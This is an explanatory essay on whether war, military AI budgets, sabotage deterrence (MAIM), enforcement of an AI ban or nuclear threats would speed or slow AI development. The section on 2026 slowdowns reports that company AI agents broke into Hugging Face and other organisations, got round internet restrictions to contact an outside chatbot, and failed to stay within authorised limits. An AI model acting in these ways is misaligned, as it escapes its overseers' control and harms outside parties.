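The Cold War is a closer parallel, because governments were preparing for a war that never came and spent much of the money on computers. In the 1950s the US Air Force paid IBM to build the machines for SAGE, a network for tracking Soviet bombers. In the early 1960s the Minuteman missile and the Apollo Moon programme bought most of the first integrated circuits, or computer chips, when they were too expensive for almost anyone else. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, which the government set up after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, funded the early AI laboratories at MIT and Stanford and built the network that grew into the internet.

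All this surely brought modern AI forward, perhaps by many years, though we can't know how AI would have developed without Minuteman. But money can achieve little when the science isn't ready. In 1983 the same agency, by then called DARPA, began Strategic Computing, a ten-year programme to give the armed forces intelligent machines, including a vehicle that drove itself. It spent about $1 billion and helped develop faster computers, but it came nowhere near machine intelligence. The fear of falling behind was real, as Japan had just announced a rival programme, but the computers of the time were far too slow for the methods that work now.

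### Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine has changed what armed forces want from AI. Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can recognise a target and finish the attack alone is much more valuable than it was before 2022. Ukraine also uses Delta, a system that gathers battlefield information for commanders. WOWO's *Pentagon Request Jumps From $225M To $55B For Drones*, a copy of a Fox News story, connects the American request for AI-enabled drones to the fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East, where cheap drones have overwhelmed expensive defences. The technical chief of Neros, an American drone maker that stands to gain from the request, told The Guardian he saw it as a sign that the Pentagon was taking feedback from the Ukrainian front seriously.

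None of this has done much for general AI. A drone that picks out a tank needs only a small vision model that runs on a cheap chip, and engineers had good ones before the invasion. The largest AI advances of the same years came from companies in the United States and China selling chatbots and programming tools. The war in Ukraine has mainly sped up the military use of AI, by giving armed forces years of combat footage to train models on and a reason to buy quickly.

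### American and Chinese money in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration's budget for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026, is the largest recent attempt to turn fear of war into money for AI. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) opens with Trump's argument that "these very troubled and dangerous times" call for a military budget of $1.5 trillion instead of $1 trillion. (The Department of War is the new name for the Department of Defense.) Most of the money for AI and drones is in a separate $350 billion package. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the technology part as follows:

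| Item | Request |
|---|---|
| Drones, and defences against them | $53.6 billion |
| Government-owned AI infrastructure | $46.0 billion |
| "AI-enabled deterrence", with the details classified | $2.4 billion |
| AI projects meant to set a faster pace for the department | $0.5 billion |

The infrastructure money would pay for secure data centres and their processors. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) reports that $29.5 billion of the request is for supercomputing. *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, puts the total for AI and for linking the military services' command systems at $58.5 billion, including the $46 billion.

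Congress seems unlikely to approve most of this. Trump asked again for the $350 billion in November, but *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026) calls the full request a long shot. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said it was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). The Senate's bill moves nearly $69 billion of the package into the ordinary budget, and MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that it provides $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drones. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $40.6 billion for long-term munitions contracts and $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile shield. If most of that also came out of the $69 billion, the remainder could not cover the full $46 billion of AI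 infrastructure.

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, made the AI money harder to get. It used up munitions and money, and its unpopularity helped Democrats win both houses of Congress in November. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump’s $1.5 trillion defense budget to be blocked by democrats* reports that they are likely to accept a total defense budget of only about $1 trillion. The request itself came from preparing for war rather than from this war, since the Pentagon's acting comptroller told reporters, in remarks carried by the radio station 95.3 The Beach, that officials had drawn up the budget before the fighting started.

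Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, describes how the war left less money for AI in the existing military budget. In June the White House told the whole national security establishment to adopt AI faster. But armed forces mostly buy AI software from the same accounts that pay for training and maintenance, and the war had drained them. An $87.6 billion emergency request to Congress included $21 billion to replace munitions but no dedicated line for AI software. Lackey discloses that his company sells such software, but his argument still fits the budget figures, since generals who are short of missiles will replace them before buying software.

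China discloses less about its military spending than the United States does. The Star's *The AI race* (2026) gives China's military budget for 2025 as 1.78 trillion yuan, or about $245 billion, compared with around $850 billion for the United States. Nobody seems to have published a total for China's military AI spending since CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used contracts from 2020 to calculate that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. AI or autonomy accounted for about 1.9 per cent of the PLA's public contracts. The South China Morning Post compared the CSET figure with estimates that the Pentagon spent $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion on AI in the same year, plus $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion on unmanned and autonomous systems.

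More recent evidence shows what the PLA wants to buy, but not how much it pays. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests to suppliers from 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments more than a crash programme. Many were aimed at commercial firms that had never worked for the armed forces, and the PLA was using Chinese language models that companies had trained on American chips. The public can no longer find these requests online, so outsiders have one less way to judge China's progress.

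Companies develop AI for ordinary customers and armed forces in both countries adapt it, whereas in the 1940s governments paid for new technologies that civilians used later. The original Manhattan Project had no commercial competitors, unlike AI, which the US Department of Energy calls the next Manhattan Project.

### Is defence money large enough to matter?

Michael told senators that American AI laboratories would have spent "hundreds of billions of dollars" by the end of the next couple of years. Suppose that means $300 billion. Then the whole $46 billion for AI infrastructure, if Congress approved it and the Pentagon spent it over the same period, would buy about 15 per cent more compute. If effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year, as in the example of a two-year chip stop, the extra compute is worth:

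ln 1.15 ÷ ln 15 = 0.14 ÷ 2.71 = 0.05 years

That is about 19 days, but the true figure is probably lower. The armed forces would use much of the hardware to run AI near commanders, not to train better systems. TSMC also has no wafers to spare, so in the short run a government order would mostly take chips from companies that already wanted them.

A real war could raise military spending far more than the fear of one. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts its record $1.07 trillion at 3.22 per cent of American output, well below the Cold War average. Each additional percentage point of output would add about $333 billion a year. Moving AI development forward by a full year would take 15 times the compute available for training. If a wartime government spent one percentage point on AI and that doubled the compute,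 development would move forward by about three months (ln 2 ÷ ln 15 = 0.26 years). Chip factories' capacity would also limit how much compute the government could add, whatever its budget.

This estimate could be too low if a national programme led to better algorithms. Bringing the best researchers from rival companies together and letting them share their methods might produce improvements that none of them would have found alone. But the programme might also lose some of those researchers. The physicists of the Manhattan Project were working against Hitler, while many AI researchers would be reluctant to build weapons or to stop publishing.

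### Would a faster race be safer?

In the RAND and Perry World House collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI quickly could be good for peace. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when each government knows that its rivals are working on it but can't tell how far they have got. States in that position tend to assume the worst and arm themselves, which frightens their rivals into doing the same. Her example is the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty helped cause crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Reaching AGI sooner would leave less time for such mistakes. Afterwards, leaders could use AGI to simulate how a blockade or sanctions would play out, and rivals whose systems gave similar forecasts would be less likely to misread each other.

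Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed, because she assumes governments can see roughly how much compute a rival uses and how well its systems score on tests. She admits this is hard to arrange, because a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides its own could end up worse off. She also accepts that AI systems may give false answers and that leaders may trust them too much, and she wants armed forces to test the systems early and agree on what to do when they fail.

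Brundage makes the strongest reply, in the next chapter. He expects that competitors who are rushing will cut corners on safety and on protecting their systems from theft. Automated forces could also start a "flash war", in which each side's machines respond to the other's before any human understands what is happening. And a government that thought a rival was weeks from being able to disable its nuclear weapons might attack first. He points out that Cold War rivals had years to develop the idea of mutual deterrence and to build up contacts between their armed forces, whereas AI could change the balance in months.

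Brundage's argument is stronger. The Berlin, Korean and Cuban crises all came after the first atomic bomb, so the technology's arrival did not end the uncertainty. Time helped, and a faster race leaves less of it. The collection's editors think the question depends partly on whether competition makes openness less likely. War fairly clearly does, since governments that expect to fight hide what they can do. Kreps's argument works best for a fast, open race between states at peace. She also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, the uncertain period will be short anyway.

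### When spending could outweigh lost chips

A small prediction market, *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, stood at 18 per cent in December 2025. This is weak evidence because traders bet with play money and the market's creator plans to settle it with a public forecast of when AGI will arrive, which could move for unrelated reasons. As one commenter wrote, nobody will be able to see what would have happened without the war.

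The arithmetic supports the traders' view. After a two-year chip stop, a single project that pooled every company's chips would still be about four months behind schedule, even if pooling gave it a tenfold gain. Without pooling, it would be 14 months behind. To close the remaining gap, algorithms would have to improve 4.7-fold a year, compared with 3-fold normally. A determined national programme might manage that, although researchers would have less compute for experiments than expected. After a four-year stop, the project would be about a year and a half behind even with complete pooling.

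So the survival of the advanced fabs matters most. If they keep working, a longer war gives military research more time to pay off, as it did for OSRD between 1940 and 1945, and gives frightened governments more reason to keep funding it. If they stop, each further year of war adds to the loss. A war that ended within weeks would be too short for a new programme to achieve anything, but it could still destroy fabs that take years to replace.

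The third condition is how far the war spreads. The wars in Ukraine and Iran left the chip industry running, but the Iran war still took money from AI software. AI development would be most likely to speed up during a long confrontation between great powers that stays short of fighting, or during a war they fight far from the chip industries of Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. A limited nuclear exchange that spared those places could also speed it up, because the surviving governments might see AI as protection against the next attack. But they would have to keep trade and electricity going, and many would have more urgent things to buy.

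## Can the threat of nuclear war slow AI without a war?

The threat of nuclear war could slow AI, but there is no sign that it has done so yet. Most plausibly, a nuclear power afraid of losing its ability to retaliate would threaten to wreck a rival's AI project, and the rival would hold back. One estimate gives about a 25 per cent chance that such threats and attacks will slow AI by six months or more. Governments could also risk nuclear war to enforce a ban on advanced AI, or a nuclear scare could make leaders more willing to agree on limits. The slowdowns of 2026 happened because AI companies lost control of their own agents, not because of nuclear threats.

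### Could AI disable a nuclear arsenal?

Rivals have the strongest reason to stop an AI project if it might take away their second strike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper in game theory, shows why with a simple model of a nuclear standoff. A state that attacks first has a probability π of destroying the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can use it. If it fails, it suffers damage D from retaliation. The attack also has an up-front cost, I. Attacking pays only if the value of winning is greater than:

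V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

Suppose the damage from retaliation is 100 and the up-front cost is 1, in whatever units the attacker uses to value victory.

| Chance that the first strike succeeds | Victory must be worth more than |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 |
| 10% | 910 |
| 50% | 102 |
| 90% | 12 |

With a 1 per cent chance of success, no realistic prize would justify an attack. If AI raised the chance to 90 per cent, the prize needed to justify one would be about 800 times smaller.

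It is doubtful that AI could find and disable an enemy's nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) discusses a claim by the AI commentator Leopold Aschenbrenner that superintelligent systems could find the weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. The paper replies that the weapons are fairly primitive and can't be hacked through a network, and that many are on submarines, whose faint noise is hard to detect in churning seawater. The systems that transmit launch orders may be easier to attack.

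James Fearon is more confident that arsenals would survive. In the RAND and Perry World House collection (Kreps and colleagues), he argues that an attacker could never rehearse such a strike in the real world, while the defender could use decoys, move weapons at random and keep its systems off networks. The argument is strong because the attacker needs near-perfect success. Destroying 95 per cent of China's 620 warheads would still leave about 30.

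But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that a leader who wrongly believes a rival is about to neutralise their country's missiles has the same reason to attack as one who is right.

That leader could also respond without interfering with the rival's AI. Goldstein and Salib suggest that nuclear states might let more people order a launch, or build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the order. A weaker state might hide a stockpile and threaten to detonate it in place, causing a nuclear winter that would harm everyone. All of these would make an accidental nuclear war more likely without slowing AI.

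### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* contains the best-known argument that such fears would hold AI back. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War idea that neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. The argument goes like this:

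1. A state that alone had superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work, might develop weapons that let it dominate every other state, perhaps by undermining nuclear deterrence. It might also lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone.
2. Its rivals could not trust a promise to use superintelligence peacefully, so they would see the project as a threat to their survival.
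3. They could do something about it. The largest data centres are too big and hot to hide underground easily, AI companies have weak security, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few firms.
4. They would therefore threaten to sabotage the project, and start with mild measures to show that they were serious.
5. The leading state would expect this and slow down, or agree to inspections and common limits, since racing ahead would probably fail and might start a war.

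*Superintelligence Strategy* arranges the possible attacks on a rival's AI projects as an escalation ladder, from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres to wider hostilities. Most of these attacks involve no nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons matter because a rival fears losing its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and because sabotage could escalate into nuclear war. If Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) slowed AI, the immediate cause would be sabotage or the fear of it.

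MAIM also works differently from MAD. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable and that both sides can count on retaliation, while neither is true of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that this is the wrong test. They argue that MAD deters by promising retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state disrupts a project before it is finished, so the threat can work even if nobody could prove who carried out the sabotage.

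Their reply shows that MAIM depends on fewer conditions than MAD, but a state must still know when a rival's project has become dangerous and be able to disrupt it without starting a war.

### Can rivals see the danger coming?

A satellite can spot a large data centre but can't show what the computers inside are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than the MAIM proposal assumes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) explains some of the difficulties. A model that gets better at ordinary programming usually gets better at AI research too. Its developers can't reliably predict how good it will be, and its abilities can keep growing after training as people give it new tools. A foreign government would have to judge all this from outside, mostly through spies.

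*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out its threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes every race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without the threat of sabotage. That is true, but it doesn't explain how a threat could slow a project whose progress outsiders can't measure.

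Another problem is where to set the red line, the activity that would provoke sabotage. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AI systems do AI research without human help. MIRI thinks a government that waited for this would have almost no time left to respond. AI research could also be automated so gradually that no single step would seem to justify an attack. This is already happening to some extent. METR attributes much of Anthropic's recent acceleration to help from AI, and no government is known to have treated that as a reason for sabotage.

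Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also think a vague red line can deter. American generals have indicated that a severe enough cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has shut down the American power grid to test that threshold.

The comparison is weak in one respect, because everyone would recognise an attack on the grid as hostile, even without knowing what response to expect. But buying more chips or automating another research task is ordinary business for an AI company, and a rival would struggle to convince anyone that it was an act of aggression.

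### Would sabotage slow AI, or start a war?

MIRI doubts that sabotage could stop a determined state. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they could go back to the last good one. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI's author had seen, the United States and China slowed each other's AI projects through sabotage, but spying, cyberattacks and missile strikes did not stop development.

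This is a serious objection to MAIM as a way to prevent superintelligence, but it partly supports the claim that such threats would slow AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly concludes that deterrence could hold back the most advanced systems for a while but would be unlikely to stop them for good. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state determined to race would have to spend money and effort protecting its data centres, leaving less for research.

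*Against racing to AGI* warns, however, that making AI projects very resistant to hacking and sabotage could be dangerous, because it would leave rivals with only the threat of missile strikes. MIRI thinks that delaying a project would be too small a penalty to deter a government that hoped to dominate the world. A rival might therefore have to threaten things unrelated to AI, which would make a wider war more likely.

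In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney lists increasingly extreme steps China could take against AI development in the United States. The mildest are cyberattacks and hiring criminals to cut cables. More extreme ones include assassinating researchers and firing conventional missiles at data centres. The most extreme are small nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure and nuclear explosions high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics over a wide area and could set AI back by years. Delaney thinks each step is much less likely than the one before.

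People who want MAIM to work may therefore have to keep AI projects easy to attack. Delaney suggests they would build data centres away from cities and military bases, so that sabotage would kill fewer people, and would not seek the highest level of cybersecurity. But weak security would let in criminals and terrorists as well as rival governments. It would also let a rival steal the model instead of disabling it, which would speed up the rival's work.

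Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say the same of an attempt to dominate the world through superintelligence, and regard sabotage as self-defence. They may be right about the ethics, but a government whose data centres had been sabotaged might not accept that the attack was self-defence.

Other specialists want to make attacks less tempting instead of threatening them. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that the country could deter conflict without interrupting its AI progress. If governments followed this advice, nuclear war might become less likely, but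 AI would not slow down.

### What are the odds?

Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless | 70% |
| China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

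Multiplying the probabilities gives 25 per cent, which Delaney describes as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months. By his own definitions, that chance should be 42 per cent, the product of the first two probabilities, because the second claim already includes the delay. The 17-point difference covers cases in which China's attacks delay American AI but the United States refuses to back down.

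Those 17 percentage points represent attacks on a nuclear power that then decides to resist, so about two-fifths of the scenarios with a delay could lead to a major war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the race to superintelligence is itself a danger because it would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into fighting.

The figures are one analyst's judgments, and small changes in them have a large effect on the product. If each claim had a probability of 50 per cent, the product would be 12.5 per cent; at 80 per cent each, it would be 51 per cent. Some specialists would give lower figures. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan 2025) treats MAIM as an example of hype about military AI. In April 2025, MIRI asked why governments were not already threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects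 if the incentives were so strong. The closest example it found was American export controls on chips. No government seems to have openly threatened to sabotage a frontier AI project since then, which suggests that leaders don't yet believe the first claim or don't think it is urgent.

### What Yudkowsky proposed in TIME

A government could also use force to uphold an agreed ban. In March 2023, more than 1,000 people, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI and has warned about AI since the early 2000s, thought the proposed pause was far too little. His TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (Yudkowsky, 2023) asked for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. Countries would shut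 down the largest groups of AI chips, track every chip sold, and lower the limit on training compute as algorithms improved.

The controversial passage concerns countries outside the agreement. Yudkowsky wrote that if one of them was building a large computing cluster, others should fear a breach of the ban more than a war, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted diplomats to make clear that preventing extinction by AI took priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange. He also wrote that allied nuclear countries should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

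So he put the ban ahead of avoiding nuclear war, but he did not ask anyone to launch or threaten a nuclear strike. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said he wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that kept researching AI, but the passage does not call for that. Futurism described his position as shutting AI down "by any means necessary", while Business Insider led with the worldwide ban. His article also came up at a White House press briefing.

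Yudkowsky later explained that he had conventional strikes in mind. The nuclear risk came from how a nuclear-armed country might respond to one. He said he was not calling for anyone to use nuclear weapons first and still supported the taboo against it.

His defenders on the Effective Altruism Forum compared the proposal to ordinary treaty enforcement, with diplomacy and sanctions before any use of force, though it would also apply to countries that had never signed the agreement. They also noted that Israel bombed nuclear facilities in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a wider war. But as another reader replied, neither country had nuclear weapons. Vice has the stronger argument here, because an airstrike on a data centre in China or the United States could easily start a war between nuclear powers.

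It would also be hard to make a credible threat of nuclear war to enforce a ban. Suppose a major power buried its data centres so deep that only nuclear weapons could destroy them. The enforcers would have to choose between a war that could kill most of their people that day and an AI project that might be harmless. The country building the data centres might carry on, expecting the enforcers to back down. Leaders do take seriously the threat of nuclear retaliation for an invasion, even though carrying it out could be just as disastrous, because invasion is an obvious, immediate loss. Only a government already convinced that a training run could kill everyone would consider it as serious as an invasion.

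### How a later draft treaty handles enforcement

MIRI has since written a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that relies on inspections and economic pressure before force. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval for those above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would ban new training runs at a scale developers have already reached. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

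The United States and China would lead the agreement and persuade other countries to join by offering access to AI infrastructure and promises of security. If a country refused, they could restrict its supply of chips, impose sanctions and deny visas to its officials or researchers. As a last resort, they could use limited force to disrupt its AI project.

This order of steps makes the plan less dangerous than an airstrike on a nuclear rival, because the two strongest AI powers would already be on the same side and would mostly be pressuring weaker countries. But if China or the United States broke the agreement, the other would be back in the situation MAIM describes, with sabotage or war as the last resort.

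The draft also estimates how much time different agreements would gain. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced a pause elsewhere, the next competitor might catch up in a couple of years. A worldwide agreement could delay superintelligence for decades. Most of the gain therefore comes from getting more countries to join, but MIRI concedes that the political will for a worldwide agreement does not exist.

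Treaties can also weaken gradually. The great powers limited their battleships after the First World War, but designers found ways around the rules, Italy understated the size of its ships, and Japan left when the limits became inconvenient. Countries would face the same temptation under an AI treaty, since a training run slightly larger than the rules allow could bring economic as well as military benefits.

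### What followed the Cuban missile crisis

A nuclear scare might supply the missing political will. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries spent thirteen days close to war. Within a year they had set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests.

The hotline followed directly from the crisis. Official messages had taken hours to send, decode and translate, and the leaders sometimes resorted to public radio broadcasts to save time. People had suggested a direct link before 1962, but now both governments saw why they needed one. They agreed to it in June 1963, and it was working by the end of August.

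The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, largely because people were frightened by radioactive fallout from tests, which was turning up in milk. The talks stalled over inspections, because an underground test could look like an earthquake and the Soviet Union would not let in as many inspectors as the Americans wanted. In August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans and British offered a narrower treaty that left out underground tests, but the Soviet Union rejected it.

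A year later the Soviet Union accepted much the same idea after less than two weeks of talks in Moscow. The crisis was probably one reason, since it had frightened President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and made them more willing to negotiate. Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China and may have wanted better relations with the West. The crisis made agreement easier, but fear of fallout had started the negotiations, and diplomats had done much of the drafting beforehand.

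The test ban treaty is still in force, and the hotline survives in a modernised form. The political opening was much shorter. Kennedy was dead by the end of 1963, and Khrushchev lost power in 1964. The first treaty to limit the two countries' long-range missiles came only in 1972. The ban did little to slow the development of nuclear weapons, because scientists moved their tests underground. Both countries carried out more tests after 1963 than before it, and the Soviet arsenal grew from about 4,000 warheads to about 40,000 by the mid-1980s.

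### Would a nuclear scare lead to limits on AI?

The agreements of 1963 dealt with slow communication and fallout, the dangers that had frightened people. The same leaders did not go on to limit other dangerous technologies. The treaty banning biological weapons came in 1972, almost ten years after the crisis, and followed President Nixon's separate decision to give up the American programme.

The effect of a future nuclear scare on AI would therefore depend on its cause. If Russia and NATO nearly went to war over a border incident, leaders would probably want better communication and fewer missiles on alert. If an AI system gave a false warning of an attack, they might ban AI from launch decisions, as Trump and Xi's understanding on human involvement in military operations already begins to do. Companies could obey such a ban and still train larger models. Limits on training would be an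 obvious remedy only if the AI race had caused the crisis, for example because one country had threatened to bomb another's data centres.

Even then, negotiators would face a harder problem than in 1963. Negotiators that year solved the dispute over inspections by banning only the tests that each side could detect from a distance. AI has no such dividing line. In the RAND and Perry World House collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that military and civilian AI are often the same technology, so inspectors who checked one would see secrets about the other. They propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military systems easy to tell apart, perhaps through special hardware or watermarks. That could make military AI easier to regulate, but civilian development could continue at full speed.

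The 1963 precedent supports one piece of MIRI's advice, to have a treaty ready before leaders want it. If leaders are open to a treaty for only a year or two after a scare, diplomats who start from nothing may not finish one in time.

### What slowed AI in 2026

The clearest slowdowns of 2026 came from the AI companies themselves. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its September account, *Path to Astra*. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. It stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

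OpenAI paused again in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training had got round the company's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then suspended other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with outside tools. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

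The companies made these pauses in response to agents that had escaped their controls and models that were becoming better at hacking. Neither company gave nuclear war as a reason. The dangers Amodei names when he calls for an industry-wide slowdown do not depend on nuclear rivalry either. Events since October have not changed this. ABC News attributes Anthropic's current delay in training its next model to safety concerns, and Trump, Xi and Putin's November statement on nuclear war set no limits on AI training.

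Nuclear danger may still have had some indirect influence. A model that can break into a company's network might one day break into a military one, so fear of AI hacking includes some fear for nuclear forces. But the companies had enough reason to stop without that possibility, because their agents had already attacked real organisations.

The pauses were also short. OpenAI's first one lasted two weeks, and by early December the company had released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Delaney's estimate covers delays of at least six months. If sabotage or a treaty slowed AI by that much, the effect would be far larger than any single pause had in 2026, but the companies could pause within days and without a rival's consent.

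## Would a delay caused by nuclear war be worth having?

A delay caused by nuclear war would probably not be worth having, even for someone who cares only about whether humanity survives. Humanity might never recover from a war severe enough to delay AI by decades, and on the available forecasts that danger looks at least as large as the danger from AI. Someone who thinks AI will very likely kill everyone can compare the same risks and reach a different answer, but only by assuming that the survivors of a nuclear war would handle AI better than people would today.

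### The argument at its strongest

Suppose advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, because nobody knows how to control it and several companies are racing to build it. A large nuclear war would be horrific, but some people would survive and their descendants could rebuild. If the war delayed AI by several decades, researchers might learn to control it, or a society made more cautious by the war might decide to build it slowly. Humanity would then be more likely to survive in the long run with the war than without it.

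The argument also needs a moral premise, usually taken from the philosopher Derek Parfit. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* summarises his view that extinction would be a far greater tragedy than the deaths of even 99 per cent of people, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing.

People worried about AI have discussed the idea mostly in online forums, usually as a thought experiment. One commenter, asked how drastic a response might have to be, suggested that a nuclear war could buy hundreds or thousands of years, but admitted that it would basically be a delaying tactic. Others replied that it would probably leave civilisation even less able to solve the problem. Another participant thought a war would stop AI only if it targeted chip factories, data centres, power supplies and the world economy, but did not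 endorse one because they thought it would be about as likely as AI to cause extinction.

Someone can predict that a war would delay AI without recommending one, just as a historian can say that the Black Death raised wages without wishing for another plague. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, Yudkowsky proposes slowing AI by banning large training runs. He treats a nuclear exchange as a possible consequence of enforcing the ban, not as a way to delay AI.

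### How many people would die?

Most of the deaths in the worst estimates come from hunger. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, cites an estimate by Xia and colleagues (2022) that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. The method was to put different amounts of soot into a climate model, use the resulting weather in models of crops and fisheries, and work out how many people each country could still feed. These are four of the six scenarios:

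| Weapons used on cities | Soot in the upper atmosphere | Deaths from the explosions | Deaths from famine by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 million tonnes | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

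In the largest war modelled, the main crops yield around 90 per cent fewer calories within four years. Explosions and famine together kill about 5.7 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the calculation, which is based on the 2010 population.

Some of these deaths would have political causes. In these estimates, countries stop trading food and people eat half the grain they now feed to livestock. If people ate all of that grain, wasted nothing and shared food equally around the world, there would be enough for everyone even in the 500-weapon case. That level of cooperation is unlikely just after a nuclear war.

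The wars are also large. Five hundred weapons is roughly what India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have between them, and 4,400 is more than all countries combined had deployed in January 2026. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, proposes baselines of 2,000 warheads for a war between major powers and 150 for a regional one. According to the review, a country is more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it.

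Scientists disagree most about how much soot would reach the stratosphere, above the weather. Soot can stay there for years, whereas rain soon washes it out of the lower atmosphere. It could rise that high if burning cities turned into firestorms, whose heat drives smoke upwards. At Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, Reisner and colleagues simulated a regional nuclear war for *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapon Exchange* (2018), and none of their runs produced a nuclear winter. Significant cooling lasted no more than five years and mainly affected the far north. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares this work with a 2014 study that did predict a nuclear winter, and attributes the difference to the amount of soot and the kind of fire each team assumed.

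The climate scientist Alan Robock and his colleagues objected that the Los Alamos team had assumed too little fuel and too much wind, left out the heat that clouds release as they form, and stopped the simulation too soon. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the team reported new runs with a range of fuel loads and said its winds were light enough for a firestorm. It accepted that accounting for the clouds would take more work than it had done.

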